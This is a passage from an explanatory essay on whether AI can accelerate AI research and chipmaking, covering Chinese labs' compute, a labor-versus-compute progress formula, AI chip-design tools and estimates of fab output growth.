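Chinese companies provide some evidence that good research does not require the most chips. Dylan Patel says that most of the leading ones have 100 to 200 megawatts each, compared with more than 5 gigawatts for Anthropic at the end of 2026, yet their models are not far behind. But Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the behavior of American models, which is easier than making the discoveries first. Their results therefore do not show that a leading company could make the same discoveries with a twenty-fifth of the compute.

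The opposing argument is that software progress depends on experiments. Researchers must train models to learn whether an idea works, and some ideas that help small models fail in large ones. Epoch AI expects slower compute growth to mean fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new methods harder to find. The threefold annual gain comes from a period when research compute was growing quickly, so it might not continue without that growth.

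A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that

research progress = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

where L is the amount of research labor, including work by AI, C is the compute available for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labor matters. If AI multiplies labor by 100 while compute stays fixed, progress becomes 10 times as fast when a is 0.5, but only 1.6 times as fast when a is 0.1. No one has measured a well for AI research done mostly by AI.

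The way AI companies divide their compute suggests that experiments are valuable, but it does not show how much research would slow without additional compute. Patel thinks Anthropic gave a growing share of its new compute to research during the summer of 2026, although serving customers would have brought in several times what the compute cost. He expects the share used for serving customers to keep falling.

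### Can AI speed up chipmaking?

AI already helps engineers design chips. Google has used a machine learning system called AlphaChip to arrange circuit blocks on several generations of TPU, though outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than other tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a way to simplify a circuit in a planned TPU. AlphaEvolve also improved scheduling in Google's data centers, recovering 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity on existing machines.

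Faster design removes only part of the wait for a new chip. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele studied the steps from tape-out to mass production on existing nodes, because their speed determines how soon better chips can help produce even better ones. If a fault in the first chips requires new masks, engineers must wait about three months for another batch.

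Fab output may be harder for AI to raise. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who has spent more than three years deploying AI in fabs estimates that human-level AI would increase the annual growth of advanced chip production from 14 percent to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. After ten years, capacity would be only 27 to 43 percent higher than without such AI. The engineer calls the estimate a guess based on personal experience and is much less sure of what such an AI could do than of where fabs have bottlenecks.

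The 14 percent starting point already looks low, since output of N5 and N3 wafers grew by about 50 percent in 2025. TSMC and its customers did this mainly by spending more and filling fabs they had already planned. Strong demand has so far raised chip output much more than this engineer expects human-level AI to raise it.
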